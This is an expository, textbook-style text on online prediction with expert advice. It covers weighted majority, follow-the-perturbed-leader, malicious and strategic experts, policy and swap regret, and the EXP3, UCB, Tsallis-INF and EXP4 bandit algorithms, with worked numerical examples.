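When every source answers the same yes-or-no question, the learner can follow the majority. If she knows that some source is never wrong, she can also drop every source that errs. Each of her mistakes then removes at least half of the remaining sources, so with $N$ sources she makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or at most three with 10 sources.

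*Weighted majority* is the version for sources that all make mistakes. The learner halves a source's weight when it is wrong and gives the answer with more weight behind it. If she makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong answer, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After $M$ mistakes the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. If the best source has made $m$ mistakes, its weight alone is $(1/2)^m$. Therefore $(1/2)^m \le N(3/4)^M$, which gives

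$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

In the randomized version, the learner gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. If a share $F$ of the weight is on the wrong answer, she errs with probability $F$, and the total weight shrinks by the factor $1 - F/2$. Her expected number of mistakes is the sum of the $F$s, and following the total weight as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le 1.39\,m + 2\ln N.$$

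With 10 sources, the best of which makes 1,000 mistakes, the guarantees are about 2,418 mistakes for the vote and 1,391 for the random draw. A smaller penalty lowers the factors 2.41 and 1.39 towards 2 and 1, but makes the term for the number of sources larger. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes that no deterministic rule can get below a factor of 2. This is because the opponent described earlier makes the learner wrong every time, while the better of two sources is wrong at most half the time.

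### Argmax on noisy totals

*Follow-the-perturbed-leader* is another way to randomize. The learner adds a random amount to each source's total loss and follows the source with the lowest noisy total. Banerjee and colleagues list both this rule and multiplicative weights among those whose regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

With the right kind of noise, the two rules are the same. Suppose each source has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, at a rate equal to the source's weight. The probability that a given source's clock rings first is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, as in multiplicative weights. The logarithm of the ringing time is $\eta L$ plus a random term that has the same distribution for every source. Following the source whose clock rings first therefore means following the one with the lowest noisy total.

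For 10 sources and 10,000 rounds, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 30 errors. A lead of one or two errors then hardly affects the choice, so the opponent gains little by creating one, but a lead of several hundred decides it. The method is useful when there are too many options to keep a weight for each, such as all the routes through a city, because the learner needs only a program that finds the best option for a given set of numbers. If the sources can watch her choices, she should draw fresh noise every round, because otherwise they could gradually infer the noise and predict her next choice.

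### Does the randomness do the work?

The improvement from 2.41 to 1.39 looks suspicious because the random draw gives the learner no extra information. Both versions of weighted majority keep the same weights and get the same feedback. The randomized version differs only in that it sometimes gives the less supported answer, as people do in the lamp task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), argues that the randomized rule's better bound comes from an assumption about the opponent, not from better predictions. If the opponent gets a copy of the random bits the rule uses, the learner's predictions stay the same, but the bound no longer holds because the opponent can now punish each choice. In his view, the proof assumes that the opponent can predict the deterministic rule's choices but not the randomized rule's. He adds that a smaller upper bound on mistakes doesn't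 imply fewer mistakes. He predicts that on real problems, where the environment can rarely anticipate the learner's choices, the deterministic version will do better if some of the sources beat chance.

This prediction has a good deal of support when the voting sources are honest. One commenter on the essay simulated sources with independent errors, and the randomized version did worse on average. If three equally weighted sources are each right 70 percent of the time, independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time, while a learner who follows one of them at random is right only 70 percent of the time because the other two can't correct its errors.

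On any fixed sequence of outcomes, the vote makes at most twice as many mistakes as the random draw is expected to make, because the vote errs only when at least half the weight is on the wrong answer, and in those rounds the random draw errs with probability at least one half. The random draw's expected mistakes have no similar limit relative to the vote's. For example, if three sources take turns being wrong and the penalty is mild, the vote never errs, while the random draw errs in about a third of the rounds.

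The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments. He agreed that randomness never helps on average once the probabilities of the possible inputs are fixed, by the same argument that favours argmax in a single choice. But he objected that people often don't know those probabilities. Suppose a string of a million bits contains 250,000 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and you have to find out which. A deterministic method may have to look at 250,001 bits if the string is a bad one for it. Someone who checks bits at random finds a one after about four tries on average, whatever the string. Aaronson said that computer scientists assume the worst because they don't want to presume which inputs they will get, not because they literally believe the world is out to get them.

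Jacob Steinhardt, in *The Power of Noise* (2014), also accepts the single-choice argument for argmax. He replies that the opponent doesn't have to be a superintelligence, only better at the game. For example, anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing by playing at random. His other main argument comes from software design. If a component works only when its inputs follow a certain probability distribution, nobody can check that condition by looking at a single input, and every program that uses the component inherits the condition. A component that works for any input is easier to reuse. Steinhardt quotes Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of argument, which is that working out the probabilities may be hard, but once people have them they should use them and stop preparing for the worst.

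Yudkowsky is right that the protection comes only from the opponent being unable to predict the choice, as in Death in Damascus. A comment on Steinhardt's essay concludes that an ordinary pseudo-random generator, though deterministic, is good enough unless an intelligent adversary might predict its output.

But it isn't arbitrary to assume that the opponent can't see the draw. Whether a source can see it before reporting depends on how the decision maker has set things up, and she can often prevent this. She also can't always rely on probabilities when a source knows her rule, as the trap game showed. Yudkowsky himself allows for this case when he says it is wise to play at random against a smarter opponent who knows one's methods. His prediction is about sources that aren't trying to exploit the rule, so it gives little guidance on those that are.

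### The cost when the sources are honest

Follow-the-leader does very well when one honest source is clearly the best. De Rooij and colleagues prove that its regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. If results are independent from round to round and one source is better on average, the lead eventually stops changing, so the regret stops growing.

A sequence that is easy for follow-the-leader can look almost the same as a terrible one. If the first source in the earlier example loses 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the second loses 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the results again alternate, but the second source is now always ahead, so follow-the-leader's regret over 1,000 rounds falls from about 500 to ½. Multiplicative weights, with the best fixed rate for 1,000 rounds, has an expected regret of about 10 on both sequences.

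How much multiplicative weights costs in easy cases depends mainly on the learning rate. Mourtada and Gaïffas consider the easiest case of all, in which one source is always right and the others are always wrong. They prove that with a fixed rate tuned for the worst case, regret still grows with $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, because the learner takes many rounds to abandon the bad sources. With the falling rate, which starts high, regret stays below a constant. If the best source's average loss is lower than every other source's by at least $\Delta$, and results are independent from round to round, the constant is

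$$\frac{4\ln N + 25}{\Delta}.$$

No rule can improve on the order of $\ln N/\Delta$ in general, but the constant is large when the sources are close. For 10 sources and a gap of 0.1 it is 342, which is stronger than the worst-case guarantee only in games of more than about 50,000 rounds. Actual performance can be much better. Mourtada and Gaïffas simulated ten sources, the best of which was wrong 30 percent of the time and the next best 40 percent. The falling rate did almost as well as follow-the-leader, and the fixed rate did worse than both.

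A learner can also start with argmax and randomize only if argmax does badly. She can calculate follow-the-leader's regret so far from the record, and this regret never decreases. Banerjee and colleagues' rule, SMART, follows the leader until the regret reaches a threshold, then switches permanently to a rule with a worst-case guarantee. Choosing when to switch is like deciding when to stop renting skis and buy a pair without knowing how long the season will last. With a suitably randomized threshold, SMART's regret is at most 1.58 times the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and the other rule's guarantee, plus 1.

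The table compares the rules for 10 sources and 10,000 rounds. SMART switches to multiplicative weights with a fixed rate.

| Rule | Expected regret if one source is always right and nine are always wrong | Regret on the worst sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | 0.9 | about 9,000 |
| Multiplicative weights, fixed rate | 54 | at most 107 |
| Multiplicative weights, falling rate | 1.8 | at most 152 |
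| SMART | at most 2.4 | at most 171 |

When true outcomes are visible and one source is far better than the rest, a learner who uses the falling rate expects to lose only about one more round than follow-the-leader does, and she rules out a loss of thousands of rounds in the worst case. The fixed rate makes sense only for someone who cares much more about avoiding the last few dozen errors in the worst case than about doing well in the easy case.

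*From Many Models, One* (2025) combines macroeconomic forecasting models both by follow-the-leader and by multiplicative weights, and notes that follow-the-leader works well when the lead seldom changes. Forecasters rarely know in advance whether the lead will change often, and no rule can do perfectly in both cases. Banerjee and colleagues prove that even with two options, every rule has some sequence on which its regret is at least 1.43 times that of follow-the-leader or the rule with the best worst-case guarantee, whichever does better on that sequence.

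## Sources that adapt to the learner

A source that knows how much the learner trusts it can choose when to lie. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) study a simple model of this in which two experts answer a yes-or-no question each round. The honest expert is right with probability $\mu$, independently each round. The malicious one wants the learner to lose as much as possible. He knows the right answer and the history of past rounds, but not what the honest expert will say in the current round.

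The learner uses multiplicative weights with a fixed penalty for each error. She forecasts the weighted average of the two answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and her loss is the distance between her forecast and the truth. If the liar holds a share $p$ of the weight and only he is wrong, she loses $p$. If she followed one expert drawn at random in proportion to weight, she would lose 1 with probability $p$. The expected losses also match when only the honest expert is wrong, so the averaged forecast and the random draw have the same expected loss in every round. Seeing her past draws wouldn't help the liar, because the weights depend only on the experts' answers.

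The learner's expected loss is $1-\mu+\mu p$ when the liar lies and $(1-\mu)(1-p)$ when he answers truthfully. With $\mu = 0.9$ and equal weights, these losses are 0.55 and 0.05. But lying also tends to reduce his influence. The experts' shares of the weight change only when they disagree, so a lie sets him back one step 90 percent of the time, while a true answer wins back a step only when the honest expert errs, which happens 10 percent of the time. On average he needs nine true answers to make up for one lie.

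### Three rules against the same liar

The argmax rule follows whichever expert has made fewer errors. Neither Etesami and colleagues nor the follow-up paper on this model analyses it, but the calculation is short. Suppose the learner follows the liar whenever the experts are tied. He lies at every tie, so she is certain to be wrong. If the honest expert was right, the liar now has one more error than him. Otherwise, they are still tied. While the liar has one more error, the learner follows the honest expert and the liar tells the truth, so the two are tied again as soon as the honest expert errs.

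In either state, then, the liar is level in the next round exactly when the honest expert errs in this one. The learner therefore follows him in a share $1-\mu$ of rounds, and always loses. In the other rounds she loses with probability $1-\mu$. Her average loss is

$$(1-\mu)\cdot 1 + \mu(1-\mu) = 1-\mu^2,$$

which is 0.19 for $\mu = 0.9$, almost twice the honest expert's error rate. The liar can't do better in the long run, since he has to earn back every lie at a rate of nine true answers to one.

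Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, use the same two-state pattern against multiplicative weights. Suppose each error halves an expert's weight and the experts start equal. The liar lies when his share is 1/2 and tells the truth when it is 1/3. He spends a tenth of the rounds in the first state, where the learner's expected loss is 0.55, and the rest in the second, where it is 0.067, so her average loss is 0.115. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can force a long-run average loss above $1-\mu^2$, whatever the fixed penalty.

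That leaves a gap between 0.115 and 0.19, but a further calculation in the same model closes it for the halving rule. For the liar to keep his influence, each step down in his weight needs a step up to match. One step up and one step down take about 11 rounds on average. Over those rounds the learner loses what the honest expert would have lost, plus the difference between the liar's higher and lower share. Per round, the extra loss is

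$$\mu(1-\mu)\times(\text{higher share}-\text{lower share}).$$

With halving, neighbouring shares differ by at most 1/6, so the extra loss is at most 0.09/6 = 0.015. Under argmax, the liar's share jumps between 0 and 1, so the extra loss is the full 0.09.

The formula also suggests that smaller steps would help. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that if the learning rate falls as $\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$ in round $t$, the long-run loss returns to $1-\mu$, or 0.10. The ordinary regret guarantee is enough to prove this, because the honest expert's errors don't depend on the liar. Under that guarantee, the learner loses at most about 118 more than the honest expert over 10,000 rounds, whatever the liar does.

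| Rule | Largest jump in the liar's influence | Long-run loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax (calculated in the same model) | 1 | 0.19 |
| Multiplicative weights, each error halves the weight | 1/6 | 0.115 |
| Multiplicative weights, falling rate | shrinks towards 0 | 0.10 |

Bayraktar and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that multiplicative weights "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". The result assumes a penalty that stays the same however long the game lasts. A learner who knows that there will be 10,000 rounds can set a much smaller penalty at the start, and her expected loss then exceeds the honest expert's by at most 59.

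The averaged forecast does equally well without randomness, so randomness itself isn't what protects her. But averaging works only if a half-wrong forecast incurs half the loss. If she has to answer yes or no, she could take a weighted vote, but with two experts the heavier one always wins. This is the same as argmax, with a loss of 0.19 even if the penalties are gentle. She has to draw at random to get the benefit of small steps in a yes-or-no choice.

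### A liar who can't see the score

Etesami and colleagues also consider a liar who must decide before the first round when to lie. They prove that the best such plan does hardly better than lying every time, and that under both plans the average loss tends to $1-\mu$.

For example, suppose the liar tells the truth for 500 rounds and then lies for 500. In the first half, the learner comes to trust him and loses almost nothing, while the honest expert makes about 50 errors. The liar can then lie about 56 times before he has made more errors than the honest expert, and the learner loses 56 in those rounds. She follows the honest expert for the remaining 444 rounds and loses about 44. Her total loss is about 100, the same as if she had followed the honest expert throughout.

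If the liar chooses in advance to lie in one round out of ten, he and the honest expert make equally many errors on average, but after 10,000 rounds the honest expert's luck typically leaves them about 30 errors apart, in either direction. When one of them is far ahead, the learner follows him and loses one round in ten, whether his errors are lies or honest mistakes. To cause more losses, the liar has to lie when she trusts him and tell the truth when she doesn't, and he can't do that without knowing how many errors each expert has made.

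The same reasoning protects argmax, because under a fixed plan the two experts are rarely close to tied. A fixed sequence ruins follow-the-leader when the opponent chooses both sources' errors, but in this model the honest expert's errors are unpredictable, which protects the learner much as randomizing her choices would. She can therefore also defend herself in this model by hiding the honest expert's answers, the weights and her own forecasts, since a liar who adapts then does no better than one who planned everything in advance.

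In simulations, Etesami and colleagues found that the advantage of adapting grew with the number of rounds. Using four equally accurate honest experts gave a result close to that for a single honest expert with their combined weight. A liar who doesn't know the right answers is much weaker. If the outcomes follow no pattern he can predict, his best strategy is to guess at random.

### What low regret does not promise

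The honest expert in this model makes the same errors whatever the learner does, so it is true that she would have lost 0.10 per round by always following him. Such claims can be false when the opponent reacts to the learner's choices.

Suppose a supplier delivers good data the month after the learner pays the full fee, and bad data the month after she pays half. Her net benefit is as follows.

| | Good data this month | Bad data this month |
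|---|---|---|
| Pay the full fee | 3 | −1 |
| Pay half | 4 | 0 |

In any given month, paying half is better by 1. A learner who always pays half has no regret, because paying in full would have been worse with the bad data she got. But she earns 0 per month, while a learner who always pays in full earns 3, despite a regret of 1 per month. In this case, a low-regret rule such as multiplicative weights leads to the worse result.

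Arora and colleagues define a measure that counts such reactions. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ if the learner's choices up to then were $x_1,\dots,x_t$. If her actual choices are $X_1,\dots,X_T$, her *policy regret* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The second term is what she would have lost by choosing $y$ from the start, with the opponent reacting to those choices. Ordinary regret instead uses $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$, the loss from choosing $y$ in round $t$ when the opponent has reacted to her earlier real choices. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad.

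No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who responds only to the learner's first choice. With ten options, at least one has a 10 percent or greater chance of being chosen first. If the learner starts with that option, every option has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every option has a loss of 0. Her expected total loss is therefore at least a tenth of the number of later rounds, while starting with any other option would have given her no loss. Her ordinary regret is zero, because all the options are equally good after the first round.

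The learner can do better if the opponent has a short memory. Arora and colleagues' method holds each choice for a batch of rounds, then updates once using the batch's average loss. If the learner in the data example decides once every ten months, a batch of full payments after a batch of half payments earns −1 once and then 3 nine times, or 2.6 per month. A batch of half payments after full ones earns 4 once and then nothing, or 0.4 per month, so the averages now favour paying in full. Batching slows learning, however. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the guaranteed bound on policy regret for its batched version grows with $T^{2/3}$.

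Newer work extends the idea to richer strategies but still restricts how the opponent reacts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent responds only to the learner's most recent policies, so its response settles once the learner has kept one policy for long enough. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) compares the learner with strategies that react to the past, and assumes that players behave similarly after similar histories. Neither assumption holds for a source that permanently punishes the learner for one early choice.

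### Steering a learner

An opponent with goals of its own can also profit from knowing how the learner learns. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the opponent could get per round by announcing a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and letting the learner respond as well as she can. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that under mild conditions an opponent can get at least about this much against any low-regret learner by playing the same strategy in every round, and that it can get more against some learners.

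The learners at risk are those that almost always choose an option with one of the best past totals. Braverman and colleagues introduced this class in 2018 and called such learners *mean-based*. Multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and common versions of EXP3 are all mean-based when tuned for low regret. The following game is based on Deng and colleagues' example. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

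| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner responds with Middle.

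Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds. The learner uses follow-the-leader, and the opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest. Left does best in the first half, so the learner settles on it. By round 500 the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the opponent switches to Bottom, Left falls below Right within about six rounds. Middle now earns 1 in every round, but it needs the whole second half to recover from −500, so the learner plays Right almost to the end and the opponent collects nearly 1,000. Multiplicative weights reacts more gradually, which reduces the opponent's gain in a short game. With a learning rate tuned for 1,000 rounds, the learner plays Right in nearly half of the first 500 rounds. The opponent loses 2 in each of those rounds, so it ends with only about 430. That is still well above the Stackelberg value, and in a game of a million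 rounds the opponent averages about 0.89 per round.

With follow-the-leader, the learner ends with a total of about 0, and so would anyone who had always played Middle or always Right. Her regret is therefore close to zero. But if she had played Middle whenever she played Right, she would have gained almost 500. *Swap regret* measures this. It is the most she could have gained by applying some fixed replacement rule $\pi$ to her own choices:

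$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\right),$$

where $i_t$ is her choice in round $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the payoff of option $i$. For a learner choosing among sources, the question is whether, in the rounds when she followed source A, she would have done better with B.

A known construction turns any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option to learn what she should play instead of it. She then chooses her probabilities so that applying all the copies' replacements leaves those probabilities unchanged. In the example, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a low-swap-regret learner who moves to Right starts a fresh record for it. Middle looks better in that record almost at once, so the opponent's plan fails.

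Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. In the rounds where she plays Right, low swap regret means that Right is close to her best response to the opponent's mix of moves in those rounds. The opponent therefore earned hardly more there than it could have by announcing that mix in advance, and announcing a mix earns at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true for her other options. Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection, since *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is some game in which an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value.

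The protection can be slow to take effect. If the learner has only 0.01 at stake in each round, an average swap regret of 0.005 allows her to make the wrong choice half the time, and the opponent may care about that choice a great deal. Hartline adds that games with private information need a stronger condition than low swap regret.

These results measure what the opponent gains, so it is less clear how much the learner should worry. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues that such learners are "predictable" and not necessarily exploitable. In the game above, the learner gets about 0 whether the opponent steers her or plays its Stackelberg strategy. In other games, being steered lowers her payoff. Hartline describes Braverman and colleagues' result that a seller can extract almost the entire value of the goods from a mean-based buyer. If an item is worth 2 or 3 to the buyer with equal probability,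 the seller's best fixed price is 2, which leaves her 0.50 on average. A seller who exploits her learning rule can take nearly all of that.

Deng and colleagues also show that steering gains the opponent nothing extra when the learner has only two options, or when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The main concern here is therefore a source with its own interests, such as an advisor who earns a commission on some of the options, rather than a purely hostile source.

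### Experts who want influence

Many sources only want the learner to listen to them and don't wish to harm her. The distance penalty rewards such experts for exaggerating, so the learner can lose good information. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one of two equally weighted experts thinks an event has a 49 percent chance and the other is certain it will happen. Their average belief is about 75 percent, but the first expert does best by reporting 0, so the learner sees a tie. In the worst case, the standard weighted majority vote with selfish experts loses at least four times as much as the best expert would have lost by reporting honestly, compared with about twice as much when the experts are honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers designed a randomized rule that keeps selfish experts truthful and lowers the factor to 2.62.

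An expert minimizes her expected squared error by reporting what she believes. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that scoring by squared error makes experts report honestly if they care about their raw weight. Freeman and colleagues object that reputation is relative, so experts care about their share of the total weight. Under multiplicative weights, that gives them a reason to misreport even with squared error.

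Suppose one of three experts believes an event has a 50 percent chance, and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight she keeps is a larger share of the total. She should therefore report more than 50 percent. If each expert's weight shrinks by half of the squared error, her best report is about 53 percent, which raises her expected share by only about 0.02 percentage points.

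Freeman and colleagues' rule removes it by updating the shares directly. If expert $i$ has share $\pi_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, her new share is

$$\pi_i\left(1-\eta\Big(\ell_i-\sum_j \pi_j\ell_j\Big)\right).$$

The shares still add up to 1, so the learner doesn't need to rescale them. An expert's new share falls linearly as her own loss rises, so she maximizes her expected share by minimizing her expected loss, which she does by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* describes this kind of linearity as a simple, general way to design truthful rules. Regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for $N$ experts over $T$ rounds. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, compared with 107 for multiplicative weights.

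The difference may be smaller in practice. Freeman and colleagues tried the rule on forecasts of American football games from a public competition, with 267 games in each of two seasons. It did almost as well as a standard form of multiplicative weights, though worse than the exponential form, which is particularly good with squared error. The forecasts had already been made for that competition, so the test can measure how much worse the truthful rule performs but not how much misreporting it would prevent.

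The rule also assumes that experts look only one round ahead. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first low-regret rule that keeps experts truthful when they care about any later round. Before each choice, the learner goes back over every past round, picks an expert at random for each, and gives that expert a penalty point with probability $1/2+\ell/4$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss in that round. The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert's report affects only that expert's chance of a point, and reporting honestly minimizes that chance. But the proof requires each expert to believe that the rounds are independent.

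This is a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader. Its regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{TN}$ instead of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Ignoring constants, that is about twice as much regret with 10 experts and 12 times as much with 1,000. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful rule can avoid this extra regret when experts look ahead, but they have no proof.

When the learner chooses several experts at once, treating every possible team as a single expert creates many options. There are 1,140 ways to pick just 3 forecasters from 20. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* shows that this approach is neither efficient nor effective, and presents truthful rules designed directly for teams.

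All these rules give an expert a reason to be honest only if she wants the learner to choose her. They can't make the liar honest, because he wants influence only to misuse it. But Freeman and colleagues' regret bound holds for any reports, including the liar's. With one liar and one honest expert who errs 10 percent of the time, their rule keeps the learner's expected loss below about 0.117 per round, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

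## EXP3 when only the chosen option's result is seen

Multiplicative weights needs the result of every source in every round, but many learners see only the result of the option they chose. If a website shows a visitor one advertisement, its owner never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another. This kind of problem is called a *bandit problem*, after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

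When a learner sees only the chosen option's result, argmax can settle permanently on the worse option. Suppose option A pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while B always pays 0.5. A learner tries each once and from then on picks the option with the higher average. If A pays nothing on its first try, which has a 20 percent chance of happening, its average is 0 and she never tries it again. She then loses 0.3 per round on average, or about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. With full feedback, she would have kept seeing A's results and soon switched to it. A saboteur can cause this loss every time by falsifying only A's first result.

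### Estimating the results she didn't see

EXP3 solves this problem by choosing at random and correcting for how likely each choice was. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced it in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives the following version for $K$ options whose losses lie between 0 and 1.

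1. Give every option an estimated total loss of 0.
2. Choose option $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{-\eta \hat L_i}$, where $\hat L_i$ is its estimated total loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate.
3. Observe the loss of the chosen option.
4. Divide that loss by the probability of having chosen the option, and add the result to the option's estimated total. Leave the other totals alone and go back to step 2.

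The division in step 4 is *importance weighting*. If option $i$ has loss $\ell_i$ in this round, its estimated loss is $\ell_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. On average that is

$$p_i\cdot\frac{\ell_i}{p_i} + (1-p_i)\cdot 0 = \ell_i,$$

so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, even for options the learner rarely tries. Without the division, an option that she seldom chose would have little recorded loss and would look good for that reason alone.

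Suppose she currently chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the losses this round are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | She draws A (80%) | She draws B (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss of A | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Estimated loss of B | 0 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of choosing A next round | 79.2% | 84.4% | 80.2% |

If she draws A, the better option, its probability falls slightly. Averaged over both possible draws, A's probability rises to 80.2 percent, almost the same as the 80.3 percent that multiplicative weights would give after seeing both losses.

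The original version of EXP3 uses rewards and chooses uniformly at random in a small share of rounds. Choosing an option can only raise its weight in this version, so without those random rounds an option with low early rewards might never be chosen again. If EXP3 uses losses instead, choosing an option can only lower its weight, so a favourite that does badly loses probability without any forced exploration. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) credits Stoltz with noticing, in 2005, that the extra exploration is unnecessary. In the earlier example, a learner who tunes EXP3 for 10,000 rounds and gets no reward from A on its first try lowers A's probability only from 50 percent to 49.6 percent.

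### What it costs to see only one result

The proof for EXP3 follows the total weight, as the one for full feedback does, and gives

$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}.$$

The first term is the same as before. The second is $4K$ times as large, mainly because dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates erratic. The square of option $i$'s estimated loss averages $\ell_i^2/p_i$. Weighting this by $p_i$ leaves at most 1 for each option, or $K$ in all. With the best learning rate, $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$, the guarantee is

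$$\sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is about 679, compared with 107 for full feedback. With $K$ options, it is $2\sqrt K$ times as large as the full-feedback guarantee.

Most of this regret is unavoidable. Auer and colleagues prove that any rule has an expected regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ for some rewards, as long as there are at least as many rounds as options. In the hard case, the rewards are random rather than chosen by an adversary. All the options but one give a reward half the time, and the remaining one does so slightly more often, but the difference is too small for the learner to identify the better option in time.

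The 679 is an average over the learner's random draws, and regret in a single run can be much worse. Auer and colleagues warn that the regret of plain EXP3 might be as large as $T^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. They designed a variant, EXP3.P, that adds a small bonus to the estimates of rarely chosen options. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound for EXP3.P which, with 10 options and 10,000 rounds, puts regret below about 3,750 with 95 percent probability. That bound is weak for 10,000 rounds, though actual regret may be much lower.

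### If results are honest and stable

A learner can do much better if each option's results come independently from a distribution that never changes. The usual method is *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound. The learner adds to each option's average a margin for what she might not know yet, and picks the option with the highest sum. One version of the sum in round $t$, for an option she has tried $n$ times, is

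$$\text{average} + \sqrt{\frac{1.5\ln t}{n}}.$$

This is argmax applied to optimistic estimates. An option with few tries has a large margin, so one bad result doesn't rule it out. In the earlier example, if A gives no reward on its first try, the learner picks B for three rounds and returns to A in round 5.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound for this version is $6\ln T/\Delta + 3$ for each inferior option, where $\Delta$ is how far its average falls below the best option's. With two options and a gap of 0.3, as in the example, the guarantee is 187 for 10,000 rounds, slightly worse than EXP3's 167. For a million rounds it is 279, compared with 1,665 for EXP3.

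A simpler method, *ε-greedy*, uses plain argmax except in a shrinking share of rounds, when it picks an option at random. Its regret can also grow logarithmically, but the learner has to set that share using a good lower limit on the smallest gap. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that performance quickly gets worse if she misjudges it.

UCB has no random element, so, like any deterministic rule, it can fail badly against an opponent who controls the results. A learner who doesn't know whether to expect an opponent would like a single rule for both situations, and researchers call such a rule *best-of-both-worlds*. The best-known example is Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm in *Tsallis-INF* (2018). It keeps EXP3's importance-weighted estimates but replaces the exponential formula. With one standard tuning, the probability of option $i$ in round $t$ is

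$$p_i = \frac{t}{(\hat L_i - x)^2},$$

where $x$ is a number below every estimated total, set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A rough calculation shows why this works. If an option is worse by $\Delta$ per round, it has fallen behind by about $\Delta t$ by round $t$. The learner then picks it with probability about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$ and loses $\Delta$ each time she does, so her expected loss in round $t$ is about $1/(\Delta t)$. Over $T$ rounds, this adds up to about $\ln T/\Delta$. Against an opponent, the regret grows with $\sqrt{KT}$, without EXP3's extra logarithm. The original proof was long, but *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives a short, self-contained one.

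### Choosing between advisers

EXP4, also from Auer and colleagues' article, extends EXP3 to a learner with $N$ advisers, each of whom recommends one of $K$ options or gives a probability for each. She keeps a weight for every adviser and chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of the advisers' total weight that supports it. She then estimates the chosen option's loss as in EXP3 and adds it to the loss of every adviser who recommended that option.

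Suppose three advisers have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the weight. The first and third recommend A and the second recommends B, so she chooses A with probability 0.7. If she draws A and loses 1, she adds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, to the estimated losses of the first and third advisers. The second adviser's total stays the same.

One result therefore teaches her something about every adviser who recommended the chosen option. This is why the guarantee, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives in the same form as EXP3's, depends only weakly on the number of advisers. With the best learning rate it is

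$$\sqrt{2TK\ln N}.$$

With 10 options, 1,000 advisers and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is about 1,175. If she treated every adviser as a separate option in EXP3, it would be 11,754, which is useless because she can't lose more than 10,000.

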